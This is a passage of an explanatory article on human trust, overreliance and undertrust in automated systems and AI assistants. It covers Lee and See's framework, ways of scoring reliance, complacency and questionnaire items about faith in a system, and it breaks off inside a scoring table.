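# Calibrated trust and overtrust in automated systems

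## What trust, reliance and overtrust mean

Overtrust in automation means trusting an automated system more than its abilities justify. Its opposite, undertrust, leads people to ignore a system that would have helped them. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, first studied these problems among people using autopilots and working in industrial control rooms. Researchers now also study them among drivers of partly automated cars and users of chatbots. Much of this work concerns people who are unsure of the right answer or of what the machine is doing, and who let the machine decide.

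In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations from people and from AI. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but still used it for help: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Whether this reliance is a mistake depends on how often the AI is right about such problems, how often the student would be right alone, and whether the student can tell a good answer from a bad one.

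### Trust and reliance

A student can rely on an AI without trusting it much, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See draw this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review whose definitions much later work uses. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance means accepting the system's advice or leaving it to act. Lee and See place both in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Factors such as workload, time and self-confidence (a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system) also influence this sequence.

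Trust can exist without reliance. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. In a study by Pal and colleagues, students thought highly of teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it heavily, because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. The study is based on eight interviews, so it cannot show how common this pattern is, and it relied on students' own reports of their behavior rather than observation.

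Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many software developers adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. They therefore object to studies that measure trust by the share of generated code a developer accepts. Time pressure, the task and the consequences of an error can change that share without changing trust.

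Where researchers have measured both, people's attitudes toward an AI system are moderately correlated with their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = .425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change people's reliance on AI but not their trust in it.

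### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three properties of trust that matches a system well. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if people trust a system that is right 95% of the time about as much as one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity can be functional, meaning that a person trusts each function or mode according to what it can do, or temporal, meaning that trust rises and falls as the situation changes what the system can do.

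A person's trust can match a system's average reliability without matching its reliability in any particular setting. Suppose a navigation program picks a good route 95% of the time on motorways and 55% of the time in old town centres, and a driver makes equal numbers of trips in each. If the driver expects a good route 75% of the time, their trust in the program is calibrated overall, but they undertrust it by 20 percentage points on motorways and overtrust it by 20 points in town centres.

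Drivers can easily make this kind of error with real driver assistance systems. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, compare adaptive cruise control, which manages speed to relieve the driver, with automatic emergency braking, which responds to an imminent crash. Both slow the car, but some cruise control systems release control below a minimum speed, so a driver who expects one to make an emergency stop has transferred trust from one function to the other. Temporal specificity matters when the weather changes. Rain can cause radar to detect obstacles that are not there, and glare disturbs cameras, so trust that suits a car on a dull, dry day may be too high an hour later.

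A person's trust can also match a system's trustworthiness by luck. Baltes and colleagues borrow from philosophy a distinction between well-grounded trust, whose level fits the system, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who reads forged performance reports may be justified in trusting a bad system. If they instead guess the right level of trust, their trust is well-grounded but not justified, and they have no particular reason to guess right about the next system.

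### Misuse, disuse and overtrust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier named the corresponding failures in behaviour. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by repeated false alarms. Lee and See apply the term misuse to people who inadvertently violate assumptions on which the automation depends. They expect overtrust to lead to misuse and undertrust to lead to disuse. As an example of disuse, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

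Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, treats overtrust as a driver's mistaken judgement that an assistance system is trustworthy. Drivers may misjudge the system's performance by assuming that because it has handled everything so far, it will handle whatever comes next. They may misjudge its process if they have never opened the manual and suppose that the details do not matter. They may misjudge its purpose if they do not understand what the system is doing and assume that it must be necessary.

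Lee and See treat overtrust as a matter of degree, whereas Inagaki treats it as a judgement that is either right or wrong. Inagaki also defines overreliance as a mistaken choice of action that follows from overtrust. This definition would exclude the student at 2 AM, who relied on the AI while doubting it. Most experimenters no longer require overreliance to follow from overtrust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behaviour and note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. From here on, overreliance means accepting a wrong output, whatever the reason.

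In Liu and Hiraoka's version of Inagaki's definition, overtrust occurs when a driver trusts a system that cannot handle the current task. Overtrust is hard to detect as it happens because the driver does not fully know the system's limits and the car's sensors cannot measure an attitude such as trust. Drivers therefore usually recognise their own overtrust only afterwards.

### Unsure of the answer, or unsure of the machine

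Researchers often treat two kinds of uncertainty as one. A person may be unsure of their own answer, or unsure what a system is doing and why.

Advice can make people doubt their own answers. For example, a doctor looks at a scan, forms a tentative view, then sees a program's reading and must decide whether to change that view. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. The sensible choice depends on how the doctor's skill compares with the program's on scans of this sort.

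When a machine acts, its user can be unsure what it is doing, even if they are confident in their own ability. A capable driver may not know whether the car has just slowed down because it detected a hazard the driver missed or because it made an error. Airline pilots had the same difficulty when automated flight control was first introduced, and wanted to know what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

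People defer to an adviser by adopting its answer, but they can defer to a machine that is already acting by doing nothing. Time also matters more when the machine is already acting. Inagaki observes that a driver can usually override adaptive cruise control, but that emergency braking is over within a few seconds, too fast for anyone to notice a fault, judge it and step in.

People consult chatbots when they are unsure of an answer, and may then also be unsure what sort of system they are consulting. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of AI assistant use, found that users were unsure what an assistant could reliably do, how to address it, and whether to regard it as a tool or a companion. When an assistant also carries out a task, users have to judge whether to rely on its actions as well as its answers.

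### How researchers score reliance

A system might be right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user might accept 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

- Agreement is the share of all outputs that the user accepts: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the user rejects: 4 of 80, or 5%.
- Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts: 14 of 20, or 70%.

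The agreement rate hides the problem because it is a weighted average. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *U* the underreliance rate and *O* the overreliance rate, then

agreement = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*O*.

If a system is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 70% of its wrong ones, the agreement rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If this user accepted every wrong output instead of none, the rate would rise by 20 percentage points. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the same change would raise it by only one point. The agreement rate is therefore a poorer measure of what people do when the system fails if the system is more reliable.

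Very different users can also have the same agreement rate. The table compares the user above with two others on a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User above | 76 | 14 | 90% | 5% | 70% | 82 |
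| More discerning user | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 50% | 90 |
| Less discerning user | 70 | 20 | 90% | 12.5% | 100% | 70 |

Accepting everything would have produced 80 correct answers. The first user's checking added two, and the least discerning user's checking cost ten.

Acceptance is also ambiguous because someone who had already decided on "yes" before the system gave the same answer may not have relied on it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person's first answer and the system's advice differ and one of them is right, and count how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice.

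Two "overreliance" figures may therefore not be comparable. Human teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering with AI help, were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The tasks differ, and so do the denominators. The 1.7% is a share of the cases in which the human began with the right answer, while the 40.0% and 37.7% are shares of the cases in which the advice was wrong. Suppose that the user with 70% overreliance had started out right in 60 of the 100 cases, and that 5 of the 14 accepted errors replaced a right first answer. That user's rate by the first study's method would be 5 out of 60, or about 8%.

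Counts of this kind suit systems that give a single answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they fit language models poorly because a reply may be partly right, its influence may build up over many turns, and a question about a career may have no correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the model's output remains in the user's final text, and whether the user achieved what they set out to do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations capture what users say next but leave most private beliefs and later decisions unobserved.

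### When deferring is the better policy

Deferring to an imperfect system can be the right choice. Suppose someone using the 80% system would be right in only 60 of 100 cases alone and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Accepting every answer gives 80 correct answers, the best this person can do. The overreliance rate is then 100%, but the person overtrusts the system only if they believe it is better than it is. A high rate is more worrying when the person could have caught the errors.

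*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which participants with an automated aid could check it against other instruments. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a response. Half had the aid, which announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

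The aid failed to report six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without one. Skitka calls it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. Some writers on warning systems use the word "reliance" only for this situation, in which a person takes the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and the students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average. This is a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction although other information contradicts it. Only one student made no commission errors. Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot explain the students' errors, because as a group they put it at about 81% when it was 94%.

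The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the other group. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the gain and loss per event stayed the same, the aid would no longer improve the overall score once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit a single missed warning could matter more than all the other events combined.

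## Theories of why an uncertain person defers

Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so overestimating a system cannot be the only reason people defer. Some theories treat deferring as a judgement about who is more likely to be right. Others explain it by the effort it saves or by who will be held responsible for a mistake.

### Comparing the system with oneself

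In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could adjust it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray proposed that operators hand over control when their trust in the automation exceeds their self-confidence. An operator whose trust is 60 out of 100 and whose self-confidence is 70 would work by hand. If several mistakes lowered her self-confidence to 50, she would switch to automatic control, although her trust had not changed. The theory may also explain why the student who thought an AI was terrible at maths still used it at 2 AM. Being stuck may have lowered the student's self-confidence below even their trust in the AI.

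John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, fitted a model to operators' choices over time. The model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, and accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of three automatic controllers. Part of this fit may come from the biases, or from operators' tendency to stay in their current mode.

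Trust alone predicts much less of people's use of automation. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) averaged the correlations between trust and use in published studies and found r = .15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. The comparison theory predicts a weak correlation if people differ widely in self-confidence, because two people with equal trust will then behave differently. In Patton's own experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

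If people decide whether to defer by simply subtracting their self-confidence from their trust, the two should have equal and opposite effects. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports roughly this pattern. In the study, 240 people chose between answering questions themselves and letting a simulated AI answer. In a model of that choice, belief in the AI's accuracy had a weight of 1.92 and self-confidence a weight of −1.54, each with a standard error of about a third. Biswas and colleagues still regard belief in the AI as the main influence, partly because self-confidence had a less consistent effect when they left that belief out of the model.

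Other behaviour fits the theory badly. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances impaired manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. If operators simply compared their trust in the automation with their self-confidence, they should switch in both directions. A defender could answer that the theory concerns what operators believe about their skill, and that their self-confidence may not have fallen when their performance did. The result would refute the theory only if operators kept manual control while rating their self-confidence below their trust.

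People do misjudge their own ability when comparing it with the automation's. Lee and See describe a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

### Why average reliability misleads

Someone who judges both sides correctly can still compare the wrong figures. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. On easy cases the person is right 90% of the time and the system 95%. On hard cases the person is right 55% of the time and the system 50%. The system's overall accuracy is

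0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86,

and the person's is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.83.

The person knows that the system is right 86% of the time, and can tell easy cases from hard ones. They compare the system's 86% with their own accuracy, so they defer on hard cases, where they are right 55% of the time, and decide alone on easy cases, where they are right 90% of the time. Both choices are wrong, because the system is less accurate than the person on hard cases and more accurate on easy ones. The person gets 82 out of 100 cases right, fewer than they would have without the system.

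The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100 under four policies. In the last column, the system is right on 70% of hard cases instead of 50%.

| Policy | System 50% right on hard cases | System 70% right on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 83 | 83 |
| Always defer | 86 | 90 |
| Defer only when unsure (hard cases) | 82 | 86 |
| Defer only on easy cases | 87 | 87 |

With the better system, deferring when unsure is correct, and deferring on every case is better still. If *h* is the share of cases that are hard, *s* the system's accuracy on them and *p* the person's, then deferring on hard cases changes the overall accuracy by

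*h*(*s* − *p*).

With the original system this is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.55), a loss of one percentage point, and with the better one it is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.55), a gain of three. The formula does not include accuracy on easy cases, which largely determines overall accuracy. If the original system's accuracy on easy cases rose to 99%, its overall accuracy would rise to about 89%. Deferring to it on hard cases would then look even more sensible but would still lose one percentage point.

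The mistake arises only when the person and the system find the same cases hard. A blurred scan, for example, may be hard for both a doctor and a program to read. If the system were right 86% of the time on easy and hard cases alike, a person who deferred only when unsure would get about 89 answers right. Doubt is a good reason to defer when it comes from a limitation the system does not share, such as tiredness or not having memorised a table of figures.

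People who use one system for many purposes can make a similar mistake across tasks. Biswas and colleagues gave participants an AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That may be too harsh, since participants could reasonably have supposed that a system good at one task was more likely to be good at another. But a user who carries over an impression from one task to the next may start out overtrusting the system at whatever it does worst.

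### Trust in place of understanding

Most users do not know how accurate a system is on a given case. They cannot inspect the software, and no set of instructions covers every situation. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when full understanding is impractical. They draw on research about organisations, where trust replaces supervision when a manager cannot watch everyone.

On their account, trust has three bases, each a kind of information about the system:

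- Performance is what the system does, including its past reliability and its ability to achieve the user's goals.
- Process is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it as they intended.

A radiologist might trust a program that looks for fractures because it found nearly all of them last year (performance), because it compares each bone with thousands of examples (process), or because its makers designed it to find fractures (purpose). If the examples all came from adults and the next patient is a child, the program's purpose seems to cover the case, but its record does not. A radiologist who knows where the examples came from has reason to be careful, while one who knows only the program's purpose may have no reason to be.

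People also infer one kind of information from another. They may take a good record as a sign of a sound method, or assume that a system can do what its designers meant it to do. The second inference is risky because the designers' intention is not evidence that the system succeeds. Lee and See expect trust based on several kinds of information to be more stable than trust based on one.

People do not always decide how much to trust a system by reasoning from such information. Lee and See describe two less demanding ways. People can judge a system by its reputation or the category it seems to belong to, or they can respond to it emotionally. For example, people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller found that gossip could counteract this effect if it suggested that false alarms were rarer than they really were.

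If trust stands in for understanding, it should matter less once people know how a system fails. Some findings fit this prediction. People will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. In experiments with simulated plants, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can learn to allow for a pump that always runs 10% too fast. The theory would be less plausible if general trust affected reliance just as strongly among people who knew a system's faults in detail.

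Lee and See add that trust and reliance reinforce each other. Someone who distrusts an automatic controller leaves it off and so never sees it work, while someone who trusts it slightly more switches it on, sees it succeed and trusts it more. Two people who start with nearly the same trust may therefore end up at opposite extremes of trust. The effect should be strongest with automation that carries out actions, because people can often watch an information display without relying on it but cannot see how a controller performs while it is switched off.

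Checking a system less can also keep trust in it too high. In John Lee's experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton's review of eye-movement studies found a similar pattern, with an average correlation of −.31 between trust and looking at the automation. People who trust a system and seldom look at it will miss some of its faults, so their trust can keep growing even while the system makes mistakes.

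### From predictability to faith

Muir, who began writing about trust in machines in the 1980s, expected it to grow in stages taken from a theory about couples. *Trust in close relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) had divided trust into predictability, dependability and faith. People first notice that a partner behaves consistently. They then conclude that the partner is a dependable person, which is a judgement about character rather than particular acts. Finally, they come to have faith that the partner will keep caring for them whatever happens.

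Faith goes beyond the evidence because the future may not resemble the past. A partner who has been kind for three years may never have had to cope with the other's serious illness. Their past kindness can't establish how they would behave then, so anyone who feels sure must be relying on something besides the evidence. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) quotes Rempel and colleagues, who call this addition "an emotional security".

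Muir applied the same three terms to machines. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if the operator can count on it as a whole. Faith is the operator's expectation that it will cope with situations its record does not cover. This expectation can be justified, as when an engineer has good reasons to think a controller will work at a temperature nobody has tried. But if the expectation is too high, the operator cannot learn this from experience so far, because the difficult situation has not yet arisen.

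Muir's theory implies that a new user's overall trust should follow their rating of the machine's predictability, and that faith should become the best predictor of trust only later. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant and found the reverse order, with faith predicting overall trust first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See attribute the reversal to the operators having read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of what it did. Lee and See therefore treat performance, process and purpose as kinds of information that people can learn in any order, not as stages.

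Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant on a laptop and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. This time dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. These plant studies have small samples, and if a participant's three ratings tend to rise and fall together, chance could easily change which one best predicts overall trust. The studies give little support to any fixed order.

In a later experiment with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor in most sessions, but faith was the best predictor when participants felt that they understood all the plant's subsystems. If faith only filled gaps in understanding, it should have mattered less to these students. Perhaps some people who report faith in a machine are drawing on what they know about how it works, in which case questionnaires about faith would partly measure that knowledge.

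The theory also fits evidence from couples poorly. Campbell and Camanto (2025), in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, compared 387 people in relationships of less than six months with 460 in relationships of more than five years. If trust grows with experience, the second group should have reported more of it. Trust was about equally high in both groups, and slightly higher in the new relationships. The same was true of predictability, dependability and faith separately. The study did not follow the same couples over time, but couples who lost trust had probably often separated before five years, which should have raised average trust in the longer relationships. Evidently, neither people nor machines need a long record to be highly trusted.

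### Saved effort and reduced attention

People may also defer because checking takes work. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It can affect a single decision, as when a pilot follows a recommendation without reading the other instruments. Complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate warrants, and it develops over a period of monitoring. Neither requires a person to overestimate the system, so the effort saved by not checking could explain the errors of Skitka's students.

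On this account, people should miss more failures when they have other things to do. Lee and See review experiments in which participants who had to monitor a highly reliable automated system while doing other tasks often failed to notice when it went wrong, while those who only had to monitor it detected almost all failures. To check whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent faults explained the result, Parasuraman, Molloy and Mouloua repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and found the same pattern. Reliable automation may add to the problem by making other instruments seem redundant. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the influences on monitoring.

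The effect of workload on reliance in general is less clear. Patton's review found no consistent pattern in the few studies that varied workload and measured both trust and use. In one of Patton's own experiments, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In another experiment, use depended on how hard participants felt they were working. People may defer to save effort only when they notice how hard they are working.

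A missed failure does not prove complacency, because nobody can check everything. Moray argued that operators may check at close to the best possible rate, given the cost of checking and the chance of a failure. He called this eutactic monitoring. If *f* is the chance that the system has failed, *L* the loss from missing a failure and *c* the cost of a check that always finds it, checking is worthwhile when

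*fL* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed failure takes an hour to fix. If the system fails once in 20 cases, each check saves three minutes on average and is worth making. If it fails once in 1,000 cases, each check saves less than four seconds, so it isn't worth making. Someone who stops checking the second system will eventually miss a failure without having been complacent. Checking becomes worthwhile again if a failure could kill someone, because the loss *L* is then far larger.

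Researchers can therefore demonstrate complacency only by comparing how often people check with how often they should. They cannot infer it from a trusting temperament. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire meant to identify those prone to complacency, then had them monitor automation of constant reliability. The people whose high scores marked them as prone to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%.

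### Authority and responsibility

A person may also follow a system because of its standing. People trust engineers they have never met because the job requires training and is regulated. They may similarly trust a program that their hospital has approved or that sounds like an expert. When an unsure person sees the system as an authority and disagrees with it, they will tend to assume that they are the one who is wrong. If this explanation is right, changing the system's apparent status should change how much users rely on it, even when they have the same evidence of its accuracy.

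A machine's status can make people less likely to defer to it as well as more likely. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid.

Someone who expects blame for their own errors, but not for errors made on a system's advice, also has a reason to follow the advice even when they doubt it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared delegation to a machine with delegation to a person. The same automatic controller ran a pump in both conditions, but they told some participants that another operator was running it. Participants who thought others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human operator, but this belief did not affect delegation to the machine. Trust was more closely related to delegation when participants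 knew they were dealing with a machine.

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but bear it alone when they work with automation. If so, the wish to share blame should usually be a weaker reason to defer to a machine than to a person. An employer could change this by asking staff to justify only their decisions to overrule the system. A more direct test would vary who answers for a mistake while keeping the system's accuracy and the effort of checking the same.

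### Whether trust is a useful concept

The explanations based on effort and blame do not need the concept of trust, and a sceptic might say that the others do not either. In 1994 the researcher Victor Riley defined trust as an operator's estimate of the probability that the automation's next action will be correct. On that definition, Lee and Moray's theory describes a comparison of two probabilities, as in the example of easy and hard cases, and "trust" is only another name for one of them.

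Lee and See reply that trust has an emotional part, which can affect behaviour before a person has formed a clear belief. They cite a gambling experiment in which healthy participants began to avoid risky choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions, but not their reasoning, kept choosing badly. The experiment involved no automation, so it shows only that feelings can guide choices like these.

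Biswas and colleagues offer more direct evidence that participants who were generally inclined to trust automation delegated more, even after allowing for how accurate they believed this particular AI to be. But participants gave that belief as a single rating from 0 to 100, and the trust questionnaire may have captured beliefs that the rating missed. To test this, researchers would also have to ask participants what kinds of error they expect and what they think the system is for. If trust still predicted reliance after accounting for these beliefs, it would be more than a summary of them.

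A different objection accepts that trust exists but denies that calibrating it is the right aim. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about which path was shorter, but that did not make taking it a good decision.

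Benk and Sokol take from decision theory a distinction between small-world problems, where the possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where some cannot be known. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the system against. A large-world problem may not have one, and the system may change what the user wants while they are using it. Delegating is also only one way to deal with uncertainty. A hiker in fog could instead wait for it to clear, turn back, or adopt a rule such as never walking on open ground in a storm. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people decide what matters and how to choose, as well as what to choose.

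They accept that calibrated trust is a sensible aim for well-defined problems. Most research on automation concerns problems of this kind, such as whether a gauge reading is normal or a pump is delivering the right flow. Lee and See's framework can also describe part of the hiker's mistake, which was to trust a tool built to find short paths as if it had been built to find safe ones. But applying the framework would not have led the hiker to think about shelter.

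Large-world problems also contain smaller questions that have answers. The hiker needs to know how long each path is and when the storm will arrive, and a tool may be reliable about distances but poor at predicting the storm. Someone choosing a career may have no correct answer, but still has to decide whether to believe an AI's figures for salaries and training costs.

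## Questionnaire items about faith in the system

Muir used the word faith for an operator's expectation that a machine will handle situations its record does not cover. Researchers cannot observe this expectation directly, so they ask people about it. *Measuring Human-Computer Trust* (Madsen and Gregor, 2000) contains 25 statements about trust, and several later questionnaires borrow from it. Five of these statements, or items, concern faith. A well-informed person could sensibly agree with most of the five, so agreement is not necessarily a sign of overtrust.

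### How Madsen and Gregor built the scale

Madsen and Gregor were interested in programs that advise people on decisions. They defined trust as how confident a user is in such a program's recommendations, actions and decisions, and how willing the user is to act on them.

Madsen and Gregor began by asking experienced computer users what they associated with trust in a computer. They used the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas alone before discussing and ranking them together. They compared the results with earlier theories, including the theory of trust between couples that Muir had borrowed. Judges then sorted the items into groups, which tested whether different people took each item to be about the same thing. Finally, Madsen and Gregor ran a principal components analysis on people's ratings, which finds sets of items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together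 and calculates how much of the variation in the ratings these sets account for.

The finished scale has five groups of five items:

- Perceived reliability: the system works properly and consistently.
- Perceived technical competence: it uses suitable methods, and its advice is as good as a highly competent person's.
- Perceived understandability: the user can follow what it does and knows how to get advice from it.
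- Faith: the user believes the system without certainty or evidence.
- Personal attachment: the user likes the system and would miss it.

The first three groups concern what users think of a system, and the last two are meant to measure how they feel about it. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, the emotional items are the strongest indicators of trust, but nobody had yet reported a full validation.

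*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports that the analysis accounted for about 70% of the variation in ratings and that the scale has an alpha of 0.94. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items, and usually lies between 0 and 1. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a review of trust questionnaires, recommends keeping alpha below 0.95, or even below 0.90, because a very high value suggests that some items repeat each other. Hoffman and colleagues did find some repetition among the reliability items.

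Alpha also rises with the number of items. If *k* items all correlate with one another at *r*, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 25 items, an average correlation of only 0.39 between items gives an alpha of 0.94. Five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.76. The alpha for the whole scale is therefore weak evidence of how well the five faith items fit together. No alpha could establish that the items measure trust, either, because 25 questions about how much people enjoy using a program might have an equally high one.

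Hoffman and colleagues complain that reports of the work don't say how people recorded their answers, while later users of the scale describe 12 points from "not at all" to "very much". All 25 items are favourable to the system, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will score high on every group of items.

### The five faith items

The wording of the items comes from *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, a collection of trust questionnaires from research on AI. The example of a well-calibrated user of an excellent system helps show what agreement with these items might mean.

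This user could easily agree with the mildest item, about believing advice without knowing "for certain" that it is correct, because people can seldom be certain of any advice. Someone who knows that a weather forecast is right 95% of the time should usually believe it, and might be undertrusting it if they refused to. Agreeing with the item would indicate overtrust only if the respondent took believing the forecast to mean treating it as if it could not be wrong.

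Agreeing with another item means believing the system "rather than myself" when uncertain about a decision. This is sound if the system is right more often than the person in such cases. In the earlier example of easy and hard cases, the person was right on 55% of the hard ones, so they should agree with the item if the system is right on 70% of them and disagree if it is right on 50%.

The same item also combines an opinion of the system with an opinion of oneself. A beginner who gets 40% of hard cases right should agree with the item even if the system gets only half of them right. The beginner's high rating would reflect a realistic view of their own skill rather than a high opinion of the system.

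In the best-solution item, a respondent who is unsure about a decision has faith that the system "will provide the best solution". This faith can also be sound, but the answer may depend on how literally the respondent takes "best". Suppose a route planner finds the fastest route on 70 trips out of 100, and a route within two minutes of it on another 25. Two drivers who both expect this performance could answer differently. One, in an unfamiliar city, might agree with the item because the planner's route is better than any they could find alone. The other might read "best" more literally and disagree because the planner misses the fastest route on 30 trips.

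Confidence in "unusual advice" is harder to justify, because wrong advice is more likely than right advice to look unusual. Suppose a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and its advice looks unusual to the user in 4% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. The user will see 38 pieces of unusual advice that are right and 30 that are wrong. Although the system is right 95% of the time overall, its unusual advice is right only about 56% of the time.

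A calibrated user could still agree with the item if the system were more accurate. If it were right 99% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, about 87% of its unusual advice would be right. The user's knowledge also matters. Good and bad advice may look unusual equally often to a complete novice, in which case advice that looks unusual is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

Only the groundless-certainty item describes a belief that nobody could justify. The respondent has "no reason to expect" that the system can solve a difficult problem, but feels certain that it will. This does not describe someone who has seen the system solve similar problems, because that person has a reason. Agreement with the item is not always overtrust. If the system can solve the problem, the person's trust is groundless but does not exceed the system's ability. Some respondents may also overlook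 the "no reason" condition and agree because years of good experience with a system have made them feel certain.

### Why agreement might indicate overtrust

Each faith item describes a user who believes in the system despite a gap in their own knowledge. The argument for treating agreement as a sign of overtrust depends on this combination. Trust based on a system's record should weaken when a case is unlike those in the record. Someone whose trust stays the same may be trusting the system to do more than it can.

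Questions about reliability would not distinguish a careless user from a careful one. If both have seen a system perform well, both will rate it as reliable, and they will differ only in what they expect of it in other situations.

Overtrust depends on what the system can do, which the faith items don't measure. They concern the user's doubts, and a user may lack evidence about a system that is in fact capable. For example, a newcomer to a hospital may believe a program that has been right for years without knowing anything about its record. A high faith score will correctly show that the newcomer lacks evidence, but the program may deserve their trust.

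### Scoring a respondent

Suppose a pharmacist uses a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations, and she rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table compares her ratings with a colleague's.

| Faith item | Pharmacist | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Believes advice without certainty | 6 | 4 |
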